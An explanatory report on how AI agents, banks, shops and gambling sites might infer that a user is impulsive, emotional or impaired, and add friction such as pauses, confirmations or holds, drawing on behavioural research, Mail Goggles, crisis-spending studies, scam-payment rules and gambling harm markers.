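# Detecting impulsive, emotional or impaired users to decide when an AI agent should slow down

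## Why an agent might slow down for some users at some moments

An AI agent takes actions for a user, such as paying, booking or sending, as well as answering questions. Designers use "friction" to mean any step that makes an action slower or harder, such as a question, confirmation, delay or block. One proposal for AI agents is state-contingent friction, which applies only when the system infers that the user is in a certain state, such as being drunk, furious or seized by a sudden urge. The system has to infer this from indirect evidence, like the hour or the wording of a request, so it will sometimes be wrong about the user.

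A user might type to an agent at 1:40 on a Sunday morning, "Buy the $900 guitar I was looking at earlier." Before online shopping, this user would have had to wait for the shop to open. With an ordinary web shop, the user still has to find the page again, log in, get up to fetch a bank card and type its number. An agent that has a record of the page and holds the payment details can buy the guitar from that one message. Nobody designed the old steps as safeguards, and they were usually a nuisance, but they gave the user minutes, or a whole night, to reconsider.

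The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), says agents can help consumers by removing friction, especially those who lack the time or confidence to compare tariffs and cancel subscriptions. It also lists loss of consumer agency as a risk, though the early shopping agents it describes still ask the user to confirm. Companies that build agents have their own reasons to prefer speed. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites Mastercard's report that its AI shopping assistant turns browsing into buying 15% to 20% more often than traditional search does.

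### Impulsive, emotional and impaired users

Impulsive, emotional and impaired states can spoil a decision in different ways. An impulsive user feels a sudden, strong desire for something within reach, such as the guitar or another bet. An emotional user is angry, frightened, grieving or elated, and the feeling can distort a choice even when no purchase is involved, as when someone writes a resignation letter at midnight. An impaired user thinks less clearly because of drink, drugs or lack of sleep, and may feel no strong desire at all. These conditions often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another. A ten-minute delay may be long enough for an urge to fade, but it does almost nothing for someone who has just drunk a bottle of wine.

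The theory most directly relevant to impulse and emotion comes from the economist George Loewenstein. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) used the term "visceral factors" for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug cravings. A visceral factor feels good or (usually) bad in itself, and it also changes how much a person wants particular things. As it grows stronger, the person focuses more on whatever would relieve it, on the present and on themselves. Drunkenness is not on the list, so the case for slowing down for an impaired user rests partly on a separate reason, which is that the person reasons badly whatever they want.

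The narrowing of attention is quite specific. Loewenstein expects a hungry person to make short-sighted trades between food now and food later, but to choose between money now and money later much as anyone else would. If that is right, a system that slowed down everything an angry user asked for would mostly delay requests that anger does not affect, like the weekly grocery order.

Loewenstein contrasted his visceral-factors account with hyperbolic discounting, the theory that people give too much weight to any immediately available reward. He objected that hyperbolic discounting cannot explain why people are impulsive about some goods and not others, or why cookie shops profit from venting baking smells into shopping malls. If immediacy alone caused impulsive choices, every instant purchase would carry much the same risk and the natural remedy would be to delay everyone, but if visceral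 factors cause them, the risk clusters in certain moments that an agent could try to detect.

Strong feelings do not always lead to worse choices, however. Loewenstein thought that people handle visceral factors sensibly at low intensity, as when someone a little sleepy leaves work early. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* reports that moderately hungry people did better than sated ones on a laboratory gambling task and on a task that involved choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Moderate hunger in a laboratory is very different from rage late at night, but the result is still a reason for an agent to look for intense states and ignore mild ones.

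### The hot-cold empathy gap

Users could protect themselves, for example by removing their card details from the agent before a night out, but only if they see the need while they are calm. They may not, because people in one emotional state tend to mispredict what they will want in another (the hot-cold empathy gap).

Loewenstein's 1996 paper distinguishes the value a person's behaviour places on a good x, written v(x, a, t), from the value the person regards as in their own interest, written v^d(x, a, t). Here a is the level of the relevant visceral factor, such as a craving, and t is the delay before the good arrives. When the good is available now (t = 0), the gap between v and v^d widens as a rises. When the good and the craving are both in the future, the two values are nearly equal, so people make sensible plans. The plans then fail because people underestimate how strongly the craving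 will influence them.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment in which Loewenstein and colleagues later measured the gap with real stakes. Over eight weeks, they studied 13 people who had stopped using heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. The researchers offered them choices between sums of cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, to be handed over five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Participants valued the extra dose at a median of $35 when they answered just after a dose, feeling satisfied, and $60 when they answered just before one, while craving. The drug, the delivery date and the craving they could expect on that date were the same in both cases, so only their condition when they answered differed. For an immediate extra dose, craving participants went up to $75.

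Thirteen people is a small group, and opioid craving is surely stronger than the wish for a guitar, but the same pattern appears in milder states. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) review experiments in which people who had just eaten were less likely than hungry people to choose a high-calorie snack for a set time in the future, and people about to exercise expected thirst to bother them less than people who had just exercised did. Their own study found large differences between the answers 35 male students gave about sexual preferences and risks in calm and aroused states. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, found a smaller effect. The direction of the effect seems fairly well established, but its size probably varies a good deal with the state and the decision, and much of the evidence concerns what people say they would do.

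A delay may help because visceral factors subside. Loewenstein suspected that high-pressure salespeople know this and make their offers expire the same day for that reason. The gap also exists between people, since calm people underestimate how strongly a feeling moves someone else. This includes a calm engineer deciding what a furious customer will tolerate.

### States and traits

A state is a passing condition, such as being drunk or angry, while a trait is a lasting one, such as having a gambling problem. Loewenstein similarly distinguished visceral factors from tastes. Visceral factors change quickly, respond predictably to outside circumstances, and do not permanently change a person's dispositions, whereas tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection.

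Temporary states and lasting traits mix in practice. In *Love on the Brain*, people with more impulsive temperaments reported riskier sexual decisions, beyond any effect of their state at the time. A pause can outlast a state, so the person decides when calmer. It may help less with a trait, because the person may be no calmer later and still want the same thing tomorrow. For example, a person with a gambling problem may need a spending limit or treatment, and a ten-minute delay is a poor substitute for either.

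A system can easily confuse a user's passing state with a lasting habit, because both can produce the same behaviour. A purchase at 3 a.m. is odd for most people but ordinary for a nurse who works nights. One safeguard is to compare a user's behaviour today with a personal baseline, a record of how that user normally behaves. Comparing the nurse with her own past nights is more likely to detect a passing state than comparing her with other customers, which picks out lasting differences in habits, but it requires the system to keep that record.

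### The five working parts, as seen in Mail Goggles

Any system that slows people down according to their state needs a signal, an inference, a decision rule, some friction, and a review of the results. In 2008 Google built a very simple one called Mail Goggles. Google's *New in Labs* (2008) announced it on 6 October under the heading "Stop sending mail you later regret". It was part of Gmail Labs, a menu of experiments that users could switch on. Gmail engineer Jon Perlow created it. Anderson's *Mail Goggles Come to Google* reports that he had sent regrettable late-night messages of his own, including a plea to an old girlfriend.

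A **signal** is something observable from which a system infers a user's state. Mail Goggles used the day and time. According to Anderson, it was active on weekends between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m.

**Inference** is the step from the signal to the user's state. The feature's inference was hardly more than a hunch that people would need it late on weekend nights, which Perlow (2008), in *Gmail Labs*, called the time "you're most likely to need it". It built no personal baseline, although users could adjust the hours by hand. Computerwoche's *Gmail Goggles* pointed out that people often send furious messages late at night while sober, so the hour could indicate anger as well as drunkenness.

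The **decision rule** determines whether an inference leads to a pause. For users who had enabled Mail Goggles, Gmail ran the check on messages sent during the chosen hours and sent mail as usual at other times. A more careful rule would also account for the stakes, since a note to a flatmate about milk needs less protection than a letter to an employer. It would also need to set how strong the agent's suspicion must be before it pauses.

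**Friction.** ITPro's *Gmail's Goggles stop drunken e-mails* describes a box that appeared after the user clicked send, with a question such as "Are you sure you want to send this?" followed by five simple sums. The user had 60 seconds to solve them. The sums took up time and also tested the user's thinking directly at the moment of sending, whereas the time of day gave only indirect evidence. bit-tech's *Gmail adds Mail Goggles* explains that somebody sober enough to do the arithmetic is probably sober enough to mean the email.

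The test also had weaknesses. It measured arithmetic, and bit-tech advised readers who were particularly poor at it to leave the feature off. It was also designed to detect impairment, so a sober but furious user who happened to be writing while the feature was active could still do the sums and send the message.

**Review.** Someone has to check afterwards whether the pauses reached the right people and helped them, and then correct the other parts. Perlow's announcement mentions no such step, and Google (2009) described all Labs features as early experiments with "no design reviews, no product analysis, and not that much testing". Google later removed Mail Goggles from Labs, according to gHacks' *Use Mail Goggles to Avoid Sending Embarassing Mail*.

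Review is hard because an abandoned message is not always a success. Anderson recalled phoning his then girlfriend one night in the 1990s and confessing his feelings. When he wrote about it, they had been happily married for more than 17 years. If something like Mail Goggles had deterred him, a simple count of abandoned calls would have included his as a regret prevented.

Asking users the next day about a pause made last night also has a flaw, because once rested they may think the pause was less necessary than it was. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* found that rested people underestimated how much fatigue had driven past behaviour, including their own, and attributed that behaviour to other causes.

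### Measures of accuracy

Five measures describe how well a detector reads a state. Sensitivity is the share of people in the state whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of people not in the state whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the state is present. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each give an agent one instruction and 50 of them are drunk, a base rate of 5%. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of the 50. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 95 of the 950 sober people. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are then correct, a precision of about 30%. If only 10 of the 1,000 were drunk, the same detector would raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and precision would fall to about 7%. Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the designer picks the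 cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more drunk people but also flags more sober ones. The AUC (area under the curve) sums up performance over all cut-offs. It is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC can still be wrong in most of its alarms when the state is rare.

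### State-contingent and uniform friction

The alternative is uniform friction, which applies to everyone who takes a given action, whatever their state. An example is requiring confirmation for every payment above $500.

*New in Labs* (Leggett, 2009) introduced Gmail's Undo Send, which, once switched on, held every outgoing message for five seconds so that the sender could call it back. Leggett distinguished between messages he regretted the next morning and mistakes he noticed at once, and he intended the delay for the mistakes. An email to the wrong Larry had prompted him to act. Because Undo Send delayed every message, it didn't need to assess the sender's state and couldn't misjudge anyone. But the delay had to be short because everybody waited every time, and five seconds doesn't help someone who will be drunk until morning. State-contingent friction can use a longer pause because fewer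 people meet it, but it requires collecting signals about users and will stop some who are sober.

Most work on slowing down AI users ties the friction to a task. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes programming tools that make users explain or predict what AI-generated code does, and a writing tool that makes short prompts slower to submit. People react very differently to the same friction. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, one participant called the friction "like a game" and another found it "liberating". A third rejected it outright. Without the friction, that participant had pasted the AI's output word for word, which is the habit the friction was meant to break. The study attributes such differences partly to a "Friction Disposition", a readiness to engage with resistance that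 users bring with them. It leaves real-time adaptation to the user's state for future work.

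## Late-night activity and unusual spending, as banks and shops see them

The time of day is the easiest signal for an AI agent to get. Every request has a timestamp, so the agent doesn't need a microphone or an analysis of the user's wording, and the crudest version doesn't need the user's history either. Mail Goggles used little more than the time of day. Banks and shops have the timestamp too, along with the amount, the payee and often years of earlier purchases. Since 2016 the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, has been urging them to help customers control their spending, particularly at night.

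### Judgement after midnight

Impulsive and harmful behaviour seems to become more likely at night, after adjusting for how few people are awake. *The Mind After Midnight* (Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with deaths by suicide in the United States. Most happen in the daytime, when most people are awake, but relative to the number of people awake, the risk was three times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as at other times. The review collects similar evidence on violence, drugs and food. For example, at one supervised drug consumption centre, the risk of an opioid overdose was 4.7 times greater at night, although visitors used less heroin then.

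An agent needs the same correction, because only people who are awake send it requests. But people awake at 3 a.m. are an unusual group. Insomnia, nightmares, alcohol and anxiety keep some of them up, and Tubbs and colleagues note that these can affect behaviour in their own right. Some of the extra risk may therefore come from who is awake rather than from the hour itself. A detector can still use the correlation between late hours and risk, but it will perform poorly on users who are up for ordinary reasons, such as a night shift.

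Tubbs and colleagues think the hour itself also contributes to the harm. The body clock has prepared the brain for sleep, and the person has usually been awake for a long time. Between about 1 a.m. and 4 a.m., good moods are at their weakest and bad moods at their strongest. The researchers suggest that people then expect too much from risky rewards, while the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-restraint, works less well. They call this the "Mind after Midnight" hypothesis. They acknowledge that the studies they cite on planning and self-control deprived people of sleep but tested them during the day, so those studies don't show how the same people would have decided at 3 a.m.

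In *Risk taking for potential losses but not gains*, Bedder, Vaghi and colleagues (2023) compared how each of 2,599 people played a smartphone game on two different days, usually at different hours. Each time, players made 30 choices between a safe option and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Later in the day, people were slightly more willing to gamble when the alternative was a certain loss. The correlation was 0.057, so the time difference explained about 0.3% of the variation in how much people's risk-taking changed. The hour made no detectable difference when there was something to gain and nothing to lose. An impulse purchase probably resembles a tempting gain more than a potential loss, so this is poor support for treating evening shoppers as reckless. The comparison covered only games played between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., so it did not test late-night behavior.

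There is more research on sleep loss, but the results are mixed. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found that people made worse decisions after losing sleep, often riskier choices in gambling tasks, and six found no significant effect. Several short nights in a row sometimes did more harm than one night without any sleep. A system that looks only at the current hour can't detect this accumulated sleep loss, though a user who has slept four hours a night all week may be more impaired at noon than a well-rested user is at 1 a.m.

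Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game. The students shifted towards risky bets, often after 15 or 20 hours. They kept learning from wins but got worse at learning from losses. If this carries over to shopping, a tired person may be less likely than usual to stop after a bad purchase.

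Yet sleep loss has little consistent effect on delay discounting, the tendency that seems closest to impulse buying. Psychologists measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Three of the six null results in the review by Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues came from economic tasks of this general sort. *The effects of sleep restriction and time of day on food-specific impulsivity* also reports that short sleep left delay discounting unchanged. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review that covers sleep along with food, nicotine and other drugs, found effects that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. This fits Loewenstein's view that a visceral factor distorts particular choices but not others, so a tired customer may take worse risks without being more impatient to buy something.

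The effect of the hour also depends on a person's chronotype, their natural tendency to be alert early or late in the day. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making*, people with a late chronotype were less willing to make an effort for a reward in the morning than in the evening. *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making* describes a test of ethical behaviour in which the effect of the hour also depended on chronotype. A rule that treated everyone as reliable at 8 a.m. and suspect at midnight would be the wrong way round for some night owls.

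A parent feeding a baby, like the nurse who works nights, may have an ordinary reason to shop at 3 a.m. A traveller's phone may show mid-afternoon while the bank's server at home records the middle of the night. Bedder and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They knew only each player's country, so they subtracted 6.5 hours from every American timestamp, which is wrong by at least an hour and a half for people on the East Coast. An agent might also carry out at 3 a.m. an instruction that the user gave calmly at noon. The relevant time is when the user decided, and a shop or bank that sees only the payment has no record of it.

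### Crisis spending

The strongest case for treating late-night activity as a warning sign comes from people who say they lose control of their money at night. Money and Mental Health's *Crisis spending, consumers and the shops that never close* (2016) singles out the hours from midnight to 5 a.m., when people are short of sleep and their families are in bed. Focus group members said they shopped late to hide it from partners, or for comfort when they couldn't sleep. One shopper quoted in the paper kept forgetting earlier orders and bought the same person three or four birthday presents. The charity also found that a few retailers, including Amazon and Asos, often seemed to send marketing emails during those hours.

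Money and Mental Health's *In Control*, a consultation paper, defines crisis spending by three conditions. It happens during a period of poor mental health, it serves an emotional or psychological need more than a material one, and it does financial harm, such as debt or lost savings. A bank can directly observe only the financial harm, and only after the money is gone. It has to infer the other two conditions.

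The charity asked 257 people who had overspent while unwell what that evidence might look like. More than two thirds said that the clearest sign was a large increase in the number of transactions over a short period. Forty per cent said that they spent more late at night when unwell. These findings are useful, but they describe how people behave when unwell, whereas a bank that sees a purchase at 2 a.m. needs to know how likely it is that the customer is unwell. According to research for Barclays that the 2016 paper cites, one in ten consumers buys online between midnight and 3 a.m. Most of them are presumably well. A rule based on the hour alone would also miss many of the people it was meant for, since only 40% of those surveyed reported spending more at night.

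Crisis spending takes several forms, which makes it harder to detect. Money and Mental Health lists manic spending, comfort spending, spending on others to win approval, reckless spending out of hopelessness, purchases that people can't explain afterwards, and spending on addictions. One respondent spent £700 on the first day of a manic episode. Another would set out to buy her daughter one party outfit and come back with fifteen. A run of purchases like that ought to stand out in a bank's records, but presents that someone buys for friends one at a time, because they feel guilty about being ill, would look like ordinary gifts.

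In the charity's larger survey of nearly 5,500 people with mental health problems, 93% said they spent more when unwell. The sample was not representative, as the charity says, and people with money troubles may have been more likely to respond. British shoppers can limit the damage by returning most online purchases within 14 days, but doing so takes some composure. In a survey described by the charity's researcher Murray (2017) in *The Shopper Stopper*, four in ten people with mental health problems who had kept the last thing they regretted buying wanted to pretend the purchase had never happened.

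Many of the remedies that respondents asked for would suit an AI agent. The 2016 paper proposes an account setting that customers would switch on while well, and that would hold any order placed at night until they confirmed it in the morning. This friction depends on the time of the order and requires no judgement about the customer's condition that night. Other respondents to the Money and Mental Health consultation research wanted restrictions that take effect when their spending changes, which is closer to state-contingent friction. They suggested a text message to the customer, a message to a friend chosen beforehand, or a daily cap on new purchases that still left enough for an emergency such as getting home.

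Money and Mental Health supports its case by claiming that everyone is more impulsive when short of sleep. That claim is too strong given the evidence on delay discounting, but the case doesn't really depend on it. A person who knows from experience that she overspends at 2 a.m. has better evidence about herself than any laboratory average provides.

### The Shopper Stopper trial

In 2017 the charity and a technology company called Plexus built the Shopper Stopper, a browser plugin that let people act on that knowledge by blocking online shops at hours they chose. It worked in Firefox and Chrome on desktop computers. During set-up, users picked shops from a list, typed in others, or pressed a single button to block more than two thousand. They also wrote a note to their later selves, starting from the prompt "Hello! It's me. You chose to close this shop for now because…", and could name a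 trusted friend who could unlock a shop.

Anyone who tried to visit a closed shop saw a page with the note, a suggested distraction and links to advice on money and mental health. The user could then leave, ask the friend for access, change the settings or remove the plugin, so it slowed shopping but did not prevent it.

About 300 people used the tool between January and September 2017. Murray reports that users most often closed shops between 9 p.m. and midnight and reopened them between 9 a.m. and noon. Amazon was one of the shops closed by 83% of users. People generally closed shops for part of the day, mostly overnight, rather than giving up online shopping. The hours each person chose amount to an estimate of when their own judgement was likely to fail.

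In 85% of cases, users who reached the block page left it immediately. In another 12%, they went to the plugin's settings, often to try to change the blocked shops or hours. The charity calls the tool "an effective way to reduce compulsive spending", but the trial doesn't support that claim. The 85% is a share of page visits, and one determined user could account for many of them. Almost anyone would also leave a page that had nothing to sell, and the person may then have gone to bed or continued shopping on a phone, where the plugin didn't work. One user admitted, "I wracked my brains trying to think of other sites I could use instead."

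Murray acknowledges that the trial could not establish whether anyone's spending changed, and that only 23 people answered the follow-up survey, too few for statistics. He describes no control group, so even a measured fall in spending would have been hard to attribute to the plugin, since people who install such a tool in January have often just resolved to spend less. The survey replies do suggest an effect that a count of purchases would miss. Several people said that seeing the block page had taught them when they were at risk, and one took it as a warning that her mood was slipping. Others found it embarrassing or infuriating. People also clicked the page's advice links less often over time, going from half of the times they saw the page in the first month to 12% in the last.

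Users of the Shopper Stopper decided in advance which hours were risky for them, so the software only had to check the clock. This avoided the hardest part of state-contingent friction, which is inferring the user's state. A nurse on night shifts or a new parent can set different hours or none. The tool doesn't help people who don't know their own pattern, or whose bad spells begin in the afternoon. For them, a system would have to detect a change in behaviour.

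### Computing a departure from a personal baseline

Lees (2020), in *How banks and retailers can help people stay in control*, argues that banks are well placed to spot unusual spending because they see a customer's purchases across many shops. He quotes one person with experience of mental health problems who wanted an alert after "a sudden increase in online spending". The simplest version of such an alert needs only the customer's average spending and a measure of how much it varies.

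Suppose a customer's weekly card purchases over the past 12 weeks number 9, 11, 10, 8, 12, 10, 9, 11, 10, 13, 8 and 9 (the figures are invented). The average is 10, and the standard deviation, which measures how much a typical week differs from the average, is about 1.5. This week the customer makes 16 purchases, which is (16 − 10) / 1.5 = 4 standard deviations above average. If the bank sends an alert at three standard deviations, this customer gets one.

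A second customer also averages 10 purchases a week, but the number varies widely, with a standard deviation of 5. A week with 16 purchases gives this customer a score of (16 − 10) / 5 = 1.2, so the bank does nothing. A rule that compared both customers with the general public would have treated them the same.

The score measures how unusual the week was but doesn't identify the cause. Christmas, a house move, a new baby or a thief using the customer's card will all raise it. The bank could add more measures, such as the share of purchases made after midnight or the number of shops the customer has never used before, and check whether several have changed at once. That should remove some false alarms. But each measure needs its own history, and most people buy so little between midnight and 5 a.m. that a few months of records give only a vague idea of what is normal for them during those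 hours.

A weekly total also arrives too late to interrupt a spree, since the bank has the full count only when the week is over. An agent that hoped to pause before the sixth purchase of the evening would need a measure of timing. Blair, Brozena and colleagues (2022), in *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health*, used one called burstiness. It starts from the gaps between successive purchases. If τ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, then r = σ/τ and burstiness is

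B = (r − 1) / (r + 1).

A value of −1 means perfectly regular spending, 0 means random timing, and values towards 1 mean bunches of purchases separated by long gaps. Two people might each buy six things in five days. The first buys one thing at the same time every day, so all five gaps are 24 hours, σ is 0 and B is −1. The second buys five things an hour apart and a sixth 116 hours later. The average gap is still 24 hours, but σ is 46, so r is about 1.9 and B is about 0.31. A daily or weekly average would not show this difference.

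Baselines can also miss slow changes, which matters a good deal for mental illness. If a bank always compares customers with their most recent 12 weeks, and spending rises slowly over several months, the average rises too and no single week looks odd. The bank could compare customers with the same season a year earlier instead, but then it would keep sending alerts to people who have just had a pay rise.

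### Inferring mood from transactions

Bipolar disorder should be easy to detect from spending, because impulsive spending is among the diagnostic criteria for mania and for hypomania, its milder form, and the mood often lasts for weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time to collect data. Blair and colleagues tried to detect it in the bank records of one person, a co-author with bipolar II disorder who had relapsed into hypomania during 2017 and 2018. They extracted 3,373 transactions from 24 monthly statements. The co-author and relatives then reconstructed the course of the illness on a standard mood chart, using old emails, photographs and text messages. They marked five months as mild, nine as moderate and the rest as free of symptoms.

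The co-author averaged 5.23 transactions a day when well, 5.49 in months with mild symptoms and 5.34 in months with moderate ones, and chance could easily explain differences of that size. The amounts spent and the burstiness of the spending didn't differ significantly either. Burstiness averaged 0.40 without symptoms and 0.38 with them when the researchers measured the gaps between transactions in days.

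Blair and colleagues also applied an isolation forest, an algorithm that picks out data points that are easy to separate from the rest, to the number of transactions in each week. This looked more promising than the first method because most of the unusually busy weeks it picked fell within the moderate phase, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. An isolation forest's user must specify in advance what share of the data is abnormal. The researchers already knew when the co-author had been ill, and they chose 5% after inspecting the results of several values. Over two years, 5% is about five weeks, so the algorithm would have picked out about five weeks even if the co-author had been well throughout. And because the moderate phase lasted nine of the 24 months, more than a third of any weeks chosen at random would be expected to fall within it.

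Finding no difference isn't strong evidence that none exists. Blair and colleagues had one patient, and the mood labels came from memory, with each covering a whole month. The symptoms built up slowly, the pattern a moving baseline handles worst. The statements also gave dates without times, so the researchers couldn't test late-night spending, one of the two warning signs from the charity's survey. They could test the other only roughly, because they couldn't tell a dozen purchases in an hour from a dozen spread over a day. They did notice that the co-author relied more on credit as the episode went on, which might be worth testing properly in other people.

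There has been little follow-up. *Money and mental health* (Adedeji, Balaskas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies that modelled the relationship between the two, found by searching five databases in May 2024. Nearly all measured people's finances by asking them. Four used objective financial records, but three of those took their records from gambling sites, a separate subject with much richer data. Only the single-patient study used bank transactions. Another of the 43 found that manic and hypomanic episodes were associated with more frequent purchases in an online game, so a link between mood and spending may well be detectable in some settings. As of that search, though, the published evidence on reading a customer's mood from a bank account consisted of one person's data and a null result.

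Banks can detect slower changes. In *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025) studied 16,742 customers of a large British bank who had lost the ability to manage their money, in many cases most likely because of dementia. A relative or other representative of each customer had registered a power of attorney with the bank. The researchers compared these customers' accounts with those of 50,226 similar customers over the ten years before registration. In the last five of those years, the customers losing capacity were less likely to buy clothes or pay for hotels in a given month, logged in to online banking less often, reported more lost cards and asked for more PIN resets.

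These are averages over thousands of people, and the differences are faint for any one customer. The difference in PIN resets was 0.002 a month, or roughly one extra reset for every 500 months of banking. The condition is also long-lasting, so records like these might justify a gentle conversation about a power of attorney, but they can't be used to tell whether a customer is confused this evening. The contrast between the two studies is discouraging for an agent deciding on a single payment, because bank data seem most informative about changes that take years, and the evidence is thinnest for passing moods.

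### Payments under a fraudster's pressure

Trendl and colleagues did find one sharp change, a rise in fraud reports in the month when the power of attorney took effect, either because a fraud had prompted the family to act or because the new attorney looked through the account and discovered an old one. To prevent fraud, banks already slow customers down based on the situation they appear to be in. In a typical case, a caller claims to be from the police or the bank's security team, says the customer's savings are in danger, and stays on the line while the customer moves the money to a "safe" account. The customer passes every identity check because they really are making the payment, but they are frightened, hurried and misinformed.

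Money and Mental Health expected the patterns of crisis spending to differ from those of fraud, and the difference helps banks detect this kind of scam. A spree consists of purchases from ordinary shops, any of which might be sensible. A scam payment often goes to an account the customer has never paid before, empties their savings, and is made during a phone call. Firms such as BioCatch also sell banks software that tracks how customers type and move the mouse. Someone being told what to type tends to enter an account number in fragments, stop for instructions, and move the mouse aimlessly while waiting. Such hesitation can suggest that another person is directing the payment, although a customer copying a number from a paper invoice will hesitate too.

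Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed British banks to delay suspected scam payments for longer. Banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that a payment results from someone else's fraud or dishonesty, it may take up to four business days from receiving the instruction while it contacts the customer or others, such as the police. It has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges. The bank needs evidence about the particular payment, so it can't use this power to hold every large transfer. The power doesn't cover a customer who is merely drunk or impulsive, because no third party has deceived them.

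In October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks began to hold for 24 hours, or reject, digital payments that would take more than half the money out of an account within a day, if the account contained at least S$50,000. The rule doesn't require banks to judge the customer's state of mind. If a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 at noon and tries to send S$15,000 at three o'clock, the second payment would bring the day's total to S$45,000, which is over half, so the bank holds or rejects it. The rule affects people paying a house deposit as well as scam victims, but house buyers can usually plan a day ahead. It doesn't protect people with less than S$50,000, for whom a smaller loss may be worse.

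In 2025 Google began piloting its version for Android phones in Britain with several banking apps, and it later extended the pilot to the United States. If a user opens a participating app while sharing the screen during a call with a number that isn't in their contacts, the phone displays a warning and a button that ends both the call and the screen sharing. The user has to wait 30 seconds before carrying on. The idea is that half a minute away from the caller's script may be enough to end the caller's influence. Google said in December 2025 that the British pilot had helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a significant amount of money. It did not compare that figure with the number of warnings shown or say how many of the calls were really scams, so the warning's precision and the money it saved are unclear.

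The combination of conditions probably keeps false alarms down. Plenty of people shop at 2 a.m., but few have an innocent reason to share their screen with a stranger while they open their bank account. An agent could weaken this protection if it made the payment itself. The user might never open the banking app that triggers Android's warning, and the bank could not detect the stops and starts of a person typing to dictation, so only the phone and the agent would be able to pick up signs of pressure.

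## Risk scores on gambling sites

Gambling sites record much more about a session than banks do about an evening's shopping, including the time and size of every bet, deposit and withdrawal, and the balance before and after each one. British operators must search these records for customers who may be coming to harm and then act, with measures ranging from a pop-up message to closing the account. Online gambling is therefore the most complete working example of software that detects risky behaviour and responds with friction. However, the scoring systems mostly identify people with a lasting gambling problem, and there is much less evidence that they can detect when someone is in a bad state on a particular night.

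### The Senet Group score

A "marker of harm" is a pattern in a customer's play that tends to accompany gambling problems. The Senet Group, an industry body set up by Britain's leading high-street bookmakers in 2014, combined nine markers into a single score after meetings between five large operators. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes the scoring. Each marker gets 0 for no risk, 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high, so the total runs from 0 to 27. The markers include late-night gambling, failed deposits, and increases in how often a person gambles or deposits. A total of 0 to 7 counts as no risk, 8 or 9 as Level 1, 10 to 14 as Level 2, and 15 or more as Level 3. The level determines the type of intervention.

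A hypothetical player normally bets on football at weekends but has spent the past month playing most nights, often after midnight. He gets 3 for late-night gambling, 3 for more frequent deposits, 2 for more frequent gambling, 1 for a failed deposit and 0 on the other five markers. His total of 9 puts him in Level 1. If his bank refused more payments and his failed-deposit rating rose to 2, he would reach 10 and move to Level 2.

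Suppose the same player has an ordinary month until one Saturday, when he loses his temper at 2 a.m. and deposits money again and again. Even with the maximum rating for both late-night gambling and deposits, he scores 6, which counts as no risk. A player needs at least three markers to reach Level 1 and at least five to reach Level 3. This keeps a nurse who plays a few hands after a night shift from being flagged for the hour alone, which gives her at most 3 points. But a short, expensive episode may bring no response if it affects only one or two markers.

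Some markers compare a player with their own past, such as whether yesterday's deposit was 2.5 times their six-month average. Others use a fixed threshold, such as 20 or more deposits in 28 days, which a steady heavy gambler may pass every month. The operator adds the points from both kinds of marker together, so the total doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a long habit.

The evidence reasonably supports including late-night play. PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017) linked the account records of about 10,000 customers of four British operators to their answers on a questionnaire about gambling problems. According to Racing Post's *New research to help operators identify at-risk gamblers*, the problem gamblers among them were more likely than others to bet between midnight and 4 a.m. As with crisis spending, it is more useful to know what share of the people active at that hour have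 a gambling problem. *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), from Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, states that this share is higher overnight than at other times.

In *Using "Markers of Harm" to Track Risky Gambling in Two Cohorts*, McAuliffe, Louderback and colleagues (2022) calculated the Senet score for two groups of online sports bettors, ten years apart. Over two years, most bettors never scored high enough for an intervention, and on an average day fewer than 1% did. Parts of the score did predict events such as account closure. The researchers thought their samples contained many low-risk people, but also that the thresholds might be too high or some markers badly designed. GVC, one of the five operators behind the markers, paid for most of the research but had no part in developing its questions or methods.

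### Models trained on players' own answers

To check whether a score identifies the right people, researchers need separate evidence of who has a problem, and they often use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions about gambling behaviour and its consequences, such as borrowing money to gamble or feeling stress from it. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", and a total of 8 or more indicates probable problem gambling. The Senet score also ranges from 0 to 27, but it is based on what players do on one site rather than what they report about their lives.

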